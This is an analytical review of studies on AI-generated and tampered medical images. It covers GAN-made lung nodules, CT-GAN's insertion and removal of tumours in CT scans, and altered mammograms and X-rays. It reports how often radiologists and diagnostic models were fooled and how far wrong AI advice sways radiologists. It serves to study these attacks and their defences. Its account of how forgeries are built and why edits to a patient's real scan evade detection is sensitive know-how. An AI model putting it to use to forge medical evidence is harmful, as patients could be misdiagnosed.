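The team reports that it convinced the first radiologist in 67% of the experiments and the second in 100%. Each experiment was a whole grid, so the first radiologist was fooled on eight of the 12 grids and the second on all 12. A grid counted if the radiologist took "several" generated nodules for real, so a reader who caught 30 out of 36 fakes could still count as fooled. The percentages therefore don't measure how likely any one fake nodule was to pass as real.

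The team also measured how many real nodules each radiologist recognised as real. The first recognised 58.56% and the second 93.52%. The second radiologist's higher score may not reflect better judgement, because a reader who couldn't tell real nodules from fakes and answered "real" 93.5% of the time would also recognise about 93.5% of the real nodules, but only 6.5% of the fakes. The second radiologist's results fit this pattern rather well, since the fakes fooled this reader on every grid. The two radiologists gave the same answer for only 44.91% of the nodules, less than the 50% that two people tossing coins would average.

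Habit doesn't fully explain the results, because the first radiologist did well on four grids. That could be skill, or the radiologist may have correctly judged some grids to be entirely fake. The 58.56% figure is a little doubtful, since the paper gives the same number for how often the two radiologists agreed on which nodules were malignant.

A fairer score, Youden's index, is the percentage of fakes that a reader correctly identifies plus the percentage of real images that she correctly identifies, minus 100. A perfect reader scores 100, and a reader who guesses scores about 0, however strongly she leans towards one answer. The index makes the later tests easier to compare.

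### Altered mammograms, and a model that was already missing cancers

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues tested a model and radiologists in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They used mammograms (breast X-rays), so their figures don't carry over directly to lung scans. The study is still useful because it measured how training affects readers.

The model classified mammograms as cancer or no cancer, with an AUC of 0.82. The team trained one GAN to add cancerous tissue to images of healthy breasts and another to remove it from images of cancerous ones. They then ran the model on altered versions of the 363 test images it had classified correctly. Its classification changed in 251 cases (69.1%).

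That total combines cancer removals, which changed the model's answer in 42 of 44 cases (95.5%), and cancer additions, which changed it in 209 of 319 (65.5%). Part of the gap probably comes from the model's bias towards answering "no cancer", which would make it easier to mislead by removing a tumour than by adding one. It had recognised only 44 of the 74 real cancers.

Surprisingly, the model recognised 65.5% of the fake cancers but only 59.5% of the real ones, and its AUC was higher on the altered images (0.94) than on the originals. One possible reason is that the GAN's discriminator had almost the same structure as the model under attack, so the generator may have learned to produce features that such a network responds to. The GAN also redrew the whole mammogram and could have added patterns that affect a model's output but mean nothing to a doctor. Radiologists' diagnoses would help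 show how much of the effect came from convincing tumours, but the team asked its readers only whether each image was real.

Five breast imaging radiologists took part in five sessions. In the first, they looked at 100 images they knew were real. The second also contained 100 real images, but the readers didn't know they were all real. The third mixed 218 real images with 218 altered ones. In the fourth, the training session, each reader studied 100 sets of three pictures: a real image, its altered version, and the difference between them. The fifth repeated the test with 440 new images, half of them altered.

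In the second session, suspicion alone led readers to reject real images. The set contained no fakes, but individual readers accepted only 53% to 92% of the images as real. Once the set contained fakes, the fourth reader accepted 94% of the real images, up from 60%, perhaps because she could compare them with the altered ones.

The often-quoted result that radiologists identified 29% to 71% of the fakes comes from the third session, before training. After training, the range was 27% to 70%. The table shows each reader's results before and after training.

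| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes identified | Real images identified | Score (0 = guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% | 23 → 15 |
| 2 (13) | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% | 16 → 14 |
| 3 (12) | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% | 35 → 48 |
| 4 (7) | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% | 65 → 65 |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% | 5 → −8 |

Only the third reader clearly improved after training, and the average score fell slightly, from 29 to 27. The second reader caught more fakes but also rejected more real images, so she had become more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. The table therefore doesn't really support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that training helped the four more experienced readers to recognise fakes with little or no downside.

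Experience didn't predict success either. The best reader had seven years of experience and the second worst had 13. The two readers who spent the longest on the images were the two least accurate.

### Small lesions are harder to fake

Early GANs were better at drawing large features than small ones such as breast tumours and lung nodules. Myong, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, used a GAN to turn normal chest X-rays into images showing a lung mass, fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart. Unusually, they asked five radiologists both to spot the fakes and to make diagnoses.

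In the first task, each radiologist judged 55 generated and 48 real X-rays, and 66.2% of their combined judgments were correct. The abstract reports that they identified the fakes in 147 of 275 judgments, but the individual readers' results add up to 159 (57.8%). They correctly judged real images to be real in 182 of 240 cases (about 76%).

In the second task, the radiologists sorted a set of real X-rays and a set of generated ones by diagnosis, choosing among the three diseases and no disease. They were right more often on the generated images (73.7%) than on the real ones (58.6%), apparently because the GAN had exaggerated the large abnormalities. Accuracy for an enlarged heart was 83.5% on the generated images and 48.3% on the real ones. For a lung mass, accuracy was lower on the generated images (25.3%) than on the real ones (38.5%), though that difference could be due to chance (P =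 0.056).

A reader who guesses among four equally common answers will be right about 25% of the time, and the radiologists recognised the fake lung masses about that often. Many of these X-rays would have passed as real, but they would have been poor evidence of cancer. The images measured only 256 × 256 pixels, which also made the real masses hard to see.

Kannan and colleagues largely avoid this problem by drawing only the nodule and leaving the rest of the scan unchanged. They showed one radiologist 50 real and 50 synthetic nodules, first in close crops and then within the whole lung.

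| | Cropped | Within the whole lung |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic nodules identified | 30 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Real nodules identified | 36 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Overall accuracy | 66% | 56% |

The radiologist was slightly worse at telling real nodules from fake ones when the images included the surrounding lung, even though this could have shown that a fake nodule was in an unlikely place or had an unnatural border. Kannan and colleagues take this as a sign that their software places nodules where real ones could occur.

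That may be right, but one reader and 100 nodules are too few to establish it. With margins of error, the 66% could be anywhere from about 56% to 75%, and the 56% from about 46% to 65%, so the drop could be chance. A nodule also looks smaller in a view of the whole lung, which makes its texture harder to judge. Still, the radiologist's accuracy on the full scans was low enough to be explained by guessing, and the radiologist called 22 of 50 real nodules synthetic. Kannan and colleagues call for larger tests with several readers.

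### X-rays from general-purpose models

In the nodule studies, specialists had to train an image generator on medical scans. By 2025, anyone with access to a commercial chatbot could ask it to generate an X-ray. Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and his colleagues tested 17 radiologists on X-rays made this way, in a study published in *Radiology* in March 2026.

The first set contained 77 real X-rays of various parts of the body and 77 generated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The radiologists didn't know the purpose of the study at first. They rated the quality of each image and gave a diagnosis, and the team then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. According to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the society that publishes the journal, only 41% "spontaneously identified AI-generated images". That was seven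 of the 17 radiologists, according to both the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, and ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026).

Ten of the 17 radiologists worked through a set in which half the images were fake and didn't report it. The other seven (41%) did, but with so few readers, the share of radiologists in general who would report fakes could be anywhere from about a fifth to two-thirds. The 41% also doesn't show how many fakes those seven had spotted, since one or two could have been enough to raise the alarm.

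Once the radiologists knew that the set contained fakes, they averaged 75% accuracy, with individual results from 58% to 92%. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a similar result for images from an adapted version of Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose diffusion model.

Tordjman's team ran a separate test with 55 real chest X-rays and 55 generated by RoentGen, a chest X-ray diffusion model that Stanford researchers built. Average accuracy was 70%, and the difference from the GPT-4o set could be due to chance (P = 0.07). The press release reports that accuracy on the RoentGen set "ranged from 62% to 78%", but this is probably a mistake, because the abstract gives those numbers as the margin of error around the average.

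Years of experience again made no difference. Radiologists who specialise in bones and joints did better than the rest, perhaps because many of the images showed bones. The usual signs of a fabricated image were lungs that were too symmetrical, spines that were too straight, overly smooth bones and evenly distributed grain. Most of these clues arise because the model has drawn the whole body part, so they would be little help with a real CT scan to which someone had added one nodule.

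The team also gave the X-rays to four vision-language models. On the GPT-4o set, GPT-4o was right 85.1% of the time, GPT-5 82.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 59.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.5% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.5% on the RoentGen images, so it may have been better at recognising images from its own generator than at recognising fakes in general. These models are quite different from the detectors and classifiers that hospitals use for lung nodules, so their results are weak evidence of whether such software would notice a forgery.

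Newer image generators have made fabricated images harder to spot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested one image model from OpenAI and one from Google. Each model made some chest X-rays from only a written description based on a real patient's report. For others, it also received a normal X-ray from a different person of the same sex and similar age, and had to add the disease to it. Four radiologists judged 1,600 images, 320 of them real.

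The radiologists identified 45.0% of the fakes and accepted 92.4% of the real images. Because four out of five images were fake, they were right about only 54.5% of all images, whereas calling every image fake would have given 80% accuracy. Their score of 37 shows that they had some ability to tell the images apart, but they leaned strongly towards "real". They didn't know how many fakes there were, and doctors seldom have reason to doubt that an X-ray is genuine.

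The readers detected 56.1% of the fake X-rays that the models had made from text alone, but only 34.0% of those based on a real image. For the OpenAI model's fakes based on a real image, the rate was 30.2%. A fake that starts from a real X-ray keeps much of that person's anatomy and the grain of the original picture, so the model generates less of the image from scratch.

### Whole images and edited ones

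The same pattern appears across the studies. The table gives the score for each test in which the radiologists knew they were looking for fakes. For the mammograms, the scores are from before training.

| Study | Synthetic images | Score (0 = guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Tordjman and colleagues | X-rays from GPT-4o | 50 |
| Wang and colleagues | Chest X-rays from text alone | 49 |
| Tordjman and colleagues | Chest X-rays from RoentGen | 40 |
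| Myong and colleagues | Normal chest X-rays with a disease added | 34 |
| Kannan and colleagues | Nodules added to CT scans, cropped | 32 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mammograms with cancer added or removed | 29 |
| Wang and colleagues | Normal chest X-rays with a disease added | 26 |
| Kannan and colleagues | Nodules added to CT scans, whole lung | 12 |

The readers, images and years differ between studies, so the exact order doesn't mean much. But radiologists did better on images that a model had made from scratch than on real images that it had altered, and Wang's study found the same pattern with the same readers and diseases. This is worrying for lung screening because someone who wanted to change a diagnosis would probably alter the patient's own scan, since a wholly invented one would have to match the patient's earlier images and medical history.

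Wang and colleagues also tested whether a comparison image helps. They showed each reader the altered X-rays he or she had missed, each beside a real X-ray of the same disease. Readers picked out the fake 79.1% of the time when the OpenAI model had made it and 84.4% when the Google model had, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. However, they knew that exactly one image in each pair was fake, which a radiologist in a hospital would not know.

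The four readers often disagreed about which of the altered X-rays were fake. Their agreement score was 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A second radiologist might therefore catch some forgeries the first misses. If two readers each caught 34% independently, they would catch 56% between them. They would also raise nearly twice as many false alarms, because each would reject 7.6% of the genuine images, and these would be mostly different images.

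### Recognising a forgery is not the same as making a diagnosis

Zhou and colleagues reason that a radiologist who recognises an image as fake won't trust any diagnosis based on it. That seems right, but it doesn't explain what happens when she doesn't recognise it. She might accept an inserted nodule as real but judge it harmless, so the attack fails. Or she might find the texture of a 12 mm nodule slightly odd but still send the patient for tests, because she can't risk ignoring a cancer. In a visual Turing test, the first case would count as a success for the forger and the second as a success for the radiologist, even though only the second patient is harmed.

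The studies of lung images also provide almost no evidence about removed nodules. Chuquicusma and colleagues showed their readers only pictures of nodules, and Kannan and colleagues directed theirs to a nodule in every case, but a removal leaves only lung that looks healthy. The mammogram study did include removals. Before training, its readers identified on average 43% of the images from which the GAN had removed a cancer and 46% of those to which it had added one. However, they were examining every image for tampering, while a radiologist looking for nodules has no particular reason to study a patch of clear lung.

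Fakes also made up a far larger share of the images in nearly every test than they would in normal work. Suppose one in 1,000 chest X-rays were a forgery, and radiologists performed as they did on the altered images in Wang's study. Among 100,000 X-rays, they would catch 34 of the 100 forgeries and wrongly reject about 7,600 genuine images. Only about one in 225 of the images they flagged would be a forgery. In practice, radiologists would soon stop flagging such images, and they would then miss more of the forgeries.

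Some test conditions made fabricated images harder to spot. The readers saw the X-rays and mammograms at reduced resolution or in a converted format, and they had no earlier scans of the same patient. With a full medical record, they might have caught more fakes. On the other hand, most of the detection rates are averages over all of a generator's images, good and bad. An attacker needs only one convincing image and can discard the rest, much as Chuquicusma and colleagues chose the best nodules for their grids.

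## The same altered CT scans read by radiologists and a model

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky and colleagues gave three radiologists altered CT scans to diagnose as ordinary cases, rather than asking them to spot fakes as in a visual Turing test. They also ran a lung cancer model on the same scans, so the results show how often the same alteration misled both the radiologists and the model. The team, who are computer security researchers, also tested whether they could intercept scans inside a working hospital.

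### Filling a gap in a scan

CT-GAN consists of two GANs, one that adds cancer and one that removes it. Both work by in-painting. The software cuts a small cube out of a scan and blanks out its middle, and the generator fills the gap. The first nodule GANs started from random numbers, but these generators start from the tissue around the gap.

One of the two generators was trained on 169 nodules between 10 and 16 mm across, so it fills the gap with a nodule of about that size. The other was trained on parts of the lung that contained only a harmless spot under 3 mm, too small for a screening protocol to act on, so it fills the gap with what looks like ordinary lung.

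Suppose a row of voxels runs through a nodule and has these values in Hounsfield units:

−860, −850, **−300, 20, 40, 30, −250**, −840, −870

The software blanks out the five values in bold. The removal generator receives only the two values at each end, all typical of air-filled lung, and might fill the gap with −855, −845, −860, −850 and −845. The row then looks like healthy lung, with no nodule. If the row came from a healthy patient, the other generator could add a nodule by filling the gap with values like the ones in bold.

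A filling that ignored its surroundings would look wrong. A blood vessel that enters the gap on one side has to continue, branch or end in something, and real tumours often attach to the chest wall or an airway. The discriminator therefore judges the filling together with the tissue around it. With c for the surroundings and x for the true contents of the gap, the quantity the two networks compete over becomes:

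V = average of log D(c, x) + average of log(1 − D(c, G(c)))

The discriminator can reject even a perfect nodule if a vessel ends abruptly at its border. The gap is half as wide as the cube in each direction, so it takes up an eighth of the cube's volume. The generator can use the real tissue in the other seven eighths as a guide.

Both generators work in three dimensions and fill every slice of the gap at once. If a nodule were drawn separately on each slice, a radiologist scrolling through the stack might see its shape change abruptly between slices.

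Almost all of the finished scan is genuine. A CT scan of the lungs can contain more than 157 million voxels, and the gap covers 4,096 of them, or about one in 38,000.

The filling may still differ from real tissue in ways that a person can't see. In theory, training ends when the discriminator does no better than chance at telling real images from generated ones. But *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks* (Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues, 2022), a review of GANs in cancer imaging, describes reaching that point as an open research problem.

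### The blind trial

The three radiologists had 2, 5 and 7 years of experience. The model was a deep learning system for lung cancer screening that had won a 2017 competition. All four read 80 scans. Mirsky's team had added cancer to 30, removed it from another 30, and left 20 untouched. The radiologists didn't know that anyone had altered the scans.

An attack succeeded if the reader reported a cancer that the software had added, or failed to report one that it had removed. The added cancers misled the radiologists in 99% of readings, and the removals misled them in 94%. The paper reports that the alterations fooled the model every time, but one of its tables contradicts this for the removals.

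Each radiologist read 30 scans with an added cancer, for a total of 90 readings, so 99% means 89 of 90. Mirsky and colleagues attributed the one failure to human error, meaning that the radiologist overlooked the nodule, so no radiologist saw an added nodule and dismissed it.

They also show a failed removal. The software had added too much artificial grain to the repaired area, which made it look like a hazy, "ground-glass" cancer. The reader correctly concluded that the patient might have cancer, but only because of this flaw in the forgery.

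Three quarters of the scans in the blind trial were forged, and every radiologist saw 30 nodules from the same generator, so they had many chances to notice any obvious flaw the nodules shared.

CT-GAN also needed no information about the model it misled. The success of a perturbation computed on a substitute model depends on how similar the substitute is to the target. An added nodule doesn't have this limitation because it contains the features that any competent radiologist or model has learned to detect. A better detector would probably be more likely to report it.

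### A correct reading of false evidence

Radiologists in the blind trial reached the wrong diagnosis for nearly all the patients with altered scans, but that does not mean they misread the images. Suppose a scan of a healthy person contains a fabricated 12 mm nodule with spikes at its edge. A radiologist who reports the nodule and sends the patient for tests has accurately described an image that was altered before she opened it, and has followed the European rule.

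For added cancers, the attack success rate measures the reader's sensitivity to large nodules. A radiologist who overlooked one large nodule in five would appear to resist 20% of these attacks. In the actual trial, the only reading counted as a failed attack was a mistake. Training radiologists to find more nodules would therefore raise the attack's success rate.

Something similar is true of removals. If the forgery is perfect, the image shows healthy lung, and a radiologist who reads it correctly will say so. She can "resist" the attack only by raising a false alarm. If the forgery is imperfect, she might find a trace of it, as happened with the grainy patch.

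In the CT-GAN trial, the radiologists and the model usually read the image correctly but were wrong about the patient. This is the main difference from an imperceptible perturbation, which makes a model misread the image. To discover the error, someone would need information from outside the image, such as an earlier scan, a repeat scan or the patient's symptoms, or would need to check the file itself.

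### What changed when the radiologists knew

In the open trial, Mirsky and colleagues told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the tampering in another 20 scans. The attack now succeeded in 60% of readings for added cancers and 87% for removed ones.

These percentages are based on few readings. They are consistent with three people each reading five scans of each kind, which would make 9 of 15 readings for added cancers and 13 of 15 for removed ones. Even if all the readings were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 80% for added cancers and from 62% to 96% for removed ones.

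The fall from 99% to 60% also doesn't isolate the effect of the warning, because the task changed as well. Readers defeated the attack in the blind trial by getting the diagnosis right, but in the open trial they had to recognise the forgery. The radiologists recognised 40% of the added nodules, but so would someone who labelled 40% of all nodules as fake at random. The detection rate means little unless we also know how many real nodules the same readers labelled as fake.

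A warning plausibly helps more with added nodules than with removed ones, since a removal leaves no nodule to examine for an odd edge or texture. Readers in the mammogram study by Zhou and colleagues found removals almost as often as additions, but a GAN had completely redrawn those images, so both kinds of change could have left the same traces.

If the pattern holds, a warning helps least when a tumour has been hidden, which is also the more dangerous case for the patient. Further tests would probably expose a fabricated tumour, but a hidden one may go unchecked for a year.

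The open trial, in which the radiologists knew about the attack, had no direct equivalent for the model. Preparing the model for the attack would have required retraining it on altered scans or adding a separate detector.

### Pasted nodules are easier to catch

Mirsky and colleagues also tested a much cruder forgery, pasting nodules into scans. One radiologist caught all ten pasted nodules but also called three real ones fake.

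They give several reasons why pasting tends to fail. Each CT scanner leaves its own pattern of noise, so tissue from another scan doesn't match the area around it. A nodule copied from elsewhere in the same scan has matching noise, but radiologists examine each nodule closely and may notice two that look the same. And a pasted tumour rarely joins the nearby vessels and airways properly.

The result suggests that CT-GAN did well in the open trial because its nodules fitted their surroundings, not just because radiologists can't spot forgeries of any kind. If this radiologist had only a 40% chance of catching each pasted nodule, the chance of catching all ten would be about one in 10,000. But this was only one radiologist, and the three false alarms show how suspicious they had become. In a hospital, each false alarm could have meant dismissing a real cancer.

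The audit of Sybil, the model that estimates cancer risk from a whole scan, provides some independent support for this explanation. Sobieski and colleagues copied nodules from one patient's scan into another's and blended them in with a diffusion model, using a setting that controlled how much it redrew. Two radiologists compared 110 pairs of original and altered images. They noticed artefacts when the software did little more than paste, and when it redrew too much, the nodule no longer looked like the original. At an intermediate setting, the nodule still looked like the original and blended in without visible artefacts. Because all the copied nodules were real, these differences came from the blending.

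### Two sets of figures

The CT-GAN results appear in two versions, and it's easy to mix them up. Besides the rates for the radiologists alone, there is a set of 99.2%, 95.8%, 70% and 90%, which treats the model as a fourth reader:

combined rate = (3 × radiologists' rate + model's rate) / 4

For added cancers in the open trial, averaging across the three radiologists and the model gives (3 × 60% + 100%) / 4 = 70%. This average understates how much the warning helped the radiologists, because a quarter of the weight goes to the model, which could not be warned.

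The second problem, a mismatch between the paper's text and its detailed results for the blind trial, is harder to explain. In the detailed results, the three radiologists missed 28, 27 and 26 of the 30 removed cancers, a total of 81 out of 90, or 90%, but the text gives 94%. The model missed 26 of the 30, but the text states that the attack fooled it every time.

The table sets out the counts. Apart from those in the third row, they are reconstructions from the published percentages.

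| Trial and alteration | Radiologists misled | Radiologists and model misled |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, cancer added | 89 of 90 (99%) | 119 of 120 (99.2%) |
| Blind, cancer removed, according to the text | 85 of 90 (94%) | 115 of 120 (95.8%) |
| Blind, cancer removed, according to the detailed results | 81 of 90 (90%) | 107 of 120 (89.2%) |
| Open, cancer added | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Open, cancer removed | 13 of 15 (87%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

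The text and the detailed results differ by four readings for the radiologists and four for the model. The final version of the paper, which is marked as published at the USENIX Security conference in 2019, still contains both sets of numbers. The abstract in the conference's official record doesn't resolve the difference, because it gives no percentages and states only that the radiologists and the model "are highly susceptible to the attack".

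The numbers may come from different stages of the work. In an early draft, Mirsky and colleagues described the evaluation as ongoing and reported that the radiologists had missed 96% of the removed cancers. They may have kept some figures from one version to the next.

Alternatively, the figures in the text may be per location and those in the detailed results per patient. Suppose the software removes one nodule from a scan, and the reader reports a suspicious spot elsewhere in the lung. The removal has worked at that location, but the patient will still have further tests. A few such cases among the radiologists' readings and a few among the model's would explain both gaps. The lower figures would then be the better guide to harm, because harm depends on whether anyone orders more tests. Both explanations for the discrepancy are guesses.

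Public data could settle part of the discrepancy. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Deepfakes* (2020) contains the 80 scans from the blind trial, the 20 from the open trial, and a table of the true status of each location. Running the 2017 model on these scans would show how many removals it catches. Working out the radiologists' share of the discrepancy would require their individual answers, which the repository doesn't list as part of the release.

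### How often both were wrong about the same patient

The discrepancy matters less for whether the radiologists and the model missed the same cancers, because even the lower figures imply a minimum overlap. One radiologist missed 28 of the 30 removed cancers and the model missed 26, so they must have missed at least 28 + 26 − 30 = 24 of the same ones. For the other two radiologists, the minimums are 23 and 22.

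The detailed results therefore imply that, across the three pairings of a radiologist with the model, both readers missed the same removed cancer in at least 69 of 90 cases (77%) and at most 78 (87%). If the text is right and the model caught nothing, both missed it in 85 of 90 cases (94%).

By the lower figures, the model caught four of the removals, so it could have helped a radiologist who had missed all four with at most four patients out of 30. By the higher figures, it could not have helped with any.

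The paper reports no such conflict for added cancers. The model flagged all 30, and the radiologists flagged them in 89 of 90 readings, so both were wrong in 89 of 90 pairings.

The radiologists answered without seeing the model's output, so the trial shows how often the two would have agreed on a false result, but not whether seeing that output would have changed the radiologists' answers.

### How far the results carry

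There were only three radiologists, and none had more than seven years of experience. The visual Turing tests found little connection between experience and skill at spotting fakes, so a more senior group might not have done better. The 90 readings come from only 30 scans, which makes them less informative than readings of 90 different scans would be. How well a removal was done probably affected all three radiologists' readings of that scan.

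The added nodules were large, at 10 to 16 mm. A nodule that size is hard to overlook and usually leads to action, so it suits an attacker who wants a false alarm. But the result provides little evidence about 5 mm nodules, which a busy radiologist might miss or leave until next year, and none about subtler changes, such as making a real nodule look a few millimetres smaller.

The blind trial may also have made radiologists more likely to notice the added cancers. At least 30 of the 80 scans contained a large nodule, many more than a radiologist would see in a normal day of screening. People who expect to find something tend to look harder, so radiologists doing routine work might overlook more of the fakes, just as they would overlook more real nodules.

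The radiologists had no earlier scans and no medical history. An earlier scan would be a strong check on a removed nodule, but might be a weaker one on an added nodule. Suppose last year's scan showed nothing larger than 3 mm, and this year's shows a fabricated 12 mm nodule. The diameter has grown at least fourfold and the volume at least 64-fold. That is at least six doublings in a year, or a doubling time of about 61 days or less, far below the 250-day limit that the European rule uses for a three-month interval. A radiologist might suspect an infection or a mix-up between patients, but might also conclude that the tumour is growing fast and send the patient for tests sooner.

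Mirsky and colleagues report that a generator could also imitate growth between one scan and the next. They left this out of the model they tested, so the trial does not show how convincing a forged series of scans would be.

The source of the scans is another weakness. Both GANs trained on 888 scans from LIDC-IDRI, and the scans in the two trials came from the same collection. The generators had therefore learned the typical grain and sharpness of the scanners that produced the test images. Forgeries might fit less well at a hospital with a different scanner or different settings. The collection has another 130 scans outside the training set, so the two trials, which used 100 scans between them, could have avoided the training scans entirely. If they did not, the generators would have trained on some of the same lungs.

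Most of the labels in LIDC-IDRI record only what radiologists suspected, so the 81 or 85 missed removals may not all have been missed cancers. This doesn't affect the finding that the software could hide a nodule from readers.

The model dates from 2017. Its age probably matters little for added nodules, because a newer detector should also report a large, realistic nodule. For removals, its age could matter more if a newer model also uses the rest of the scan instead of relying on the nodule alone.

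### What later studies add

Several later studies have tested whether people and software can detect fakes by giving them the same altered or synthetic medical images. Tordjman's team asked radiologists and vision-language models which X-rays were real. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection (2025)* reports that a purpose-built detector outperformed human experts at the same kind of task across several types of medical image. Neither comparison shows whether a forgery would lead both people and software to the same wrong diagnosis.

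Other work suggests that the model tested in the CT-GAN study isn't the only one that altered scans can fool. *M3DSYNTH* describes a collection of more than 8,500 lung CT scans with local alterations, such as added or removed nodules, and reports that they easily fool automated diagnosis tools. In 2019, Mirsky's team had to train separate networks to add and remove lesions. According to Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MedForge*, image editors that follow written instructions can now add lesions to genuine medical scans or remove them convincingly.

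The audit of Sybil comes closer to a paired test, because Sobieski and colleagues showed altered lung tissue to radiologists and also ran a model on altered scans. They gave two radiologists 40 small cubes of lung tissue, half of them real healthy tissue and half from places where the diffusion model had removed a nodule. The radiologists were right 57% of the time, statistically no better than guessing, and they tended to call the cubes real. They knew that some of the tissue was synthetic and had to examine only a small cube each time, whereas in a full scan they would first have had to find the altered spot.

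Sybil's response to the removals was less uniform than one would expect from the CT-GAN trial. The team measured how much of the predicted risk came from the nodules:

relative contribution = (risk with nodules − risk without nodules) / risk with nodules

If removing the nodules lowers Sybil's estimate from 40% to 10%, their relative contribution is 75%. If it lowers the estimate only to 38%, their contribution is 5%.

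Among patients with confirmed cancer in the public LUNA25 collection, the known tumour often contributed almost nothing to Sybil's risk estimate, which was based on the rest of the scan. In one patient, Sybil correctly predicted a high risk even though the nodules together contributed practically nothing. An attacker who removed those nodules would have misled a radiologist, but Sybil would still have predicted a high risk. In another patient, the nodules accounted for only 11% of Sybil's estimate, which was so far below the true risk that it would have given false reassurance with or without an attack.

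A model that reads the whole scan might therefore disagree with a radiologist after a nodule is removed. The 2017 model did so in at most four cases. Such a disagreement wouldn't necessarily help the radiologist, because background signs such as lung damage from smoking indicate a higher risk but don't show that a nodule is missing or where it was. A model that ignores visible tumours is also a poor second reader of genuine scans.

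The effect of an added nodule on Sybil depended on its position. Sobieski and colleagues inserted the same malignant nodule at more than 5,000 places in one patient's lungs. The model responded strongly at the base of the lung, less near the outer lining, and not at all at one of the places they examined closely. They then repeated this with 20 nodules and 12 scans, about 200,000 insertions in total, and found that the model generally gave less weight to malignant nodules near the edge of the lung. A radiologist would probably report a large fabricated nodule in many places where Sybil would give a low score. That score would be correct about the patient, but it would result from the same weak response to nodules in those places that makes Sybil miss real tumours.

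## Reader experiments with wrong AI advice

A perturbation leaves the nodule in the image, so it harms the patient only if the radiologist follows the model's wrong answer over what the image shows. Several teams have shown radiologists unaltered images with wrong AI advice to measure how often they follow it. Some teams invented the errors, and others collected cases that a real product had got wrong.

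Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. A radiologist can accept a false alarm and send a healthy person for tests, or accept a false all-clear and miss a cancer. Radiologists also make both mistakes without software, so an experiment has to compare their readings with and without the advice.

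### Ninety X-rays and an AI that didn't exist

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of how wrong AI advice affects lung cancer diagnosis. The study used 90 chest X-rays. Half showed a single biopsy-confirmed lung cancer, and the other half came from patients whose CT scans, taken within two weeks, showed no nodule. Six radiologists with 1 to 14 years of experience read all 90 images four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

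There was no AI program. One of the researchers had decided what the "AI" would report, but the team told the radiologists that they were helping to evaluate several new AI programs. The word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and the experimenter also read it aloud over a video call. The result was wrong for 12 images, with four cancers labeled normal and eight normal images labeled abnormal. It was right for the other 78, which gives an AUC of 0.87, consistent with the AUC above 0.85 that the team had promised the radiologists.

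The first session had no AI. In two later sessions the radiologists saw only the AI's one-word result, and the team told them either that it would stay in the patient's file or that the company would delete it. In the last session the result stayed on file, and a box marked the suspicious area whenever the AI reported an abnormality. The team excluded one radiologist who hadn't fully believed the cover story.

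The table gives the results for the other five, with 95% margins of error for the images on which the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | Result kept | Result deleted | Result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, AI wrongly "normal" (4 images) | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) |
| False alarms, AI wrongly "abnormal" (8 images) | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) |
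| Cancers found, AI right (41 images) | 88.3% | 95.1% | 94.7% | 97.8% |
| Normal images cleared, AI right (37 images) | 77.3% | 89.7% | 90.7% | 90.7% |

Radiologists found nearly all of the four cancers on their own, but missed between a fifth and a third of them after the AI classified the images as normal. Their average confidence on these four images, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.3 without AI and between 4.4 and 4.6 with it.

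The last two rows show why a hospital might still want such a program. When the result stayed on file without a box, the advice led each radiologist to find about three more of the 41 cancers the program got right and to miss about one more of the four it got wrong.

### What twenty readings can show

Five radiologists each read four cancers per session, which gives only 20 cancer readings. The published percentages are estimates from a statistical model, which is why 2.7% corresponds to less than one reading. They are consistent with about one miss in the first session and between four and seven in each of the others. Chance is unlikely to explain an increase that large, but the true miss rate is very uncertain.

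The 2.7% baseline is probably too low. Bernstein and colleagues explain in a supplement that they picked the 12 images from those the radiologists had read more accurately without AI. Some of that accuracy will have been luck, so a second unaided reading would probably have produced more misses. On the other 41 cancers, the same radiologists missed 11.7% without AI. If that is closer to the true baseline for the four selected cancers, false advice raised the miss rate from about 12% to 33%, which is still a large effect. The team argues that its selection made the effect look smaller, because radiologists are harder to mislead about images they can read well. Both biases could be present, and only a second unaided session could have separated them.

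Without any AI, the radiologists asked for an unnecessary CT scan in about half of their readings of the eight normal images selected for false alarms, compared with 22.7% for the other normal images. This is hard to reconcile with the supplement's account of how the team picked the eight. The supplement also states that the team wanted images in which crowded vessels or overlapping shadows could plausibly look abnormal, and such images would confuse a person too. The radiologists had only a frontal view and no medical history, and the team had told them that every patient was a smoker aged 55 to 75, so ordering a CT scan was a cautious choice. The AI's false alarms therefore mostly settled cases that the radiologists already found doubtful.

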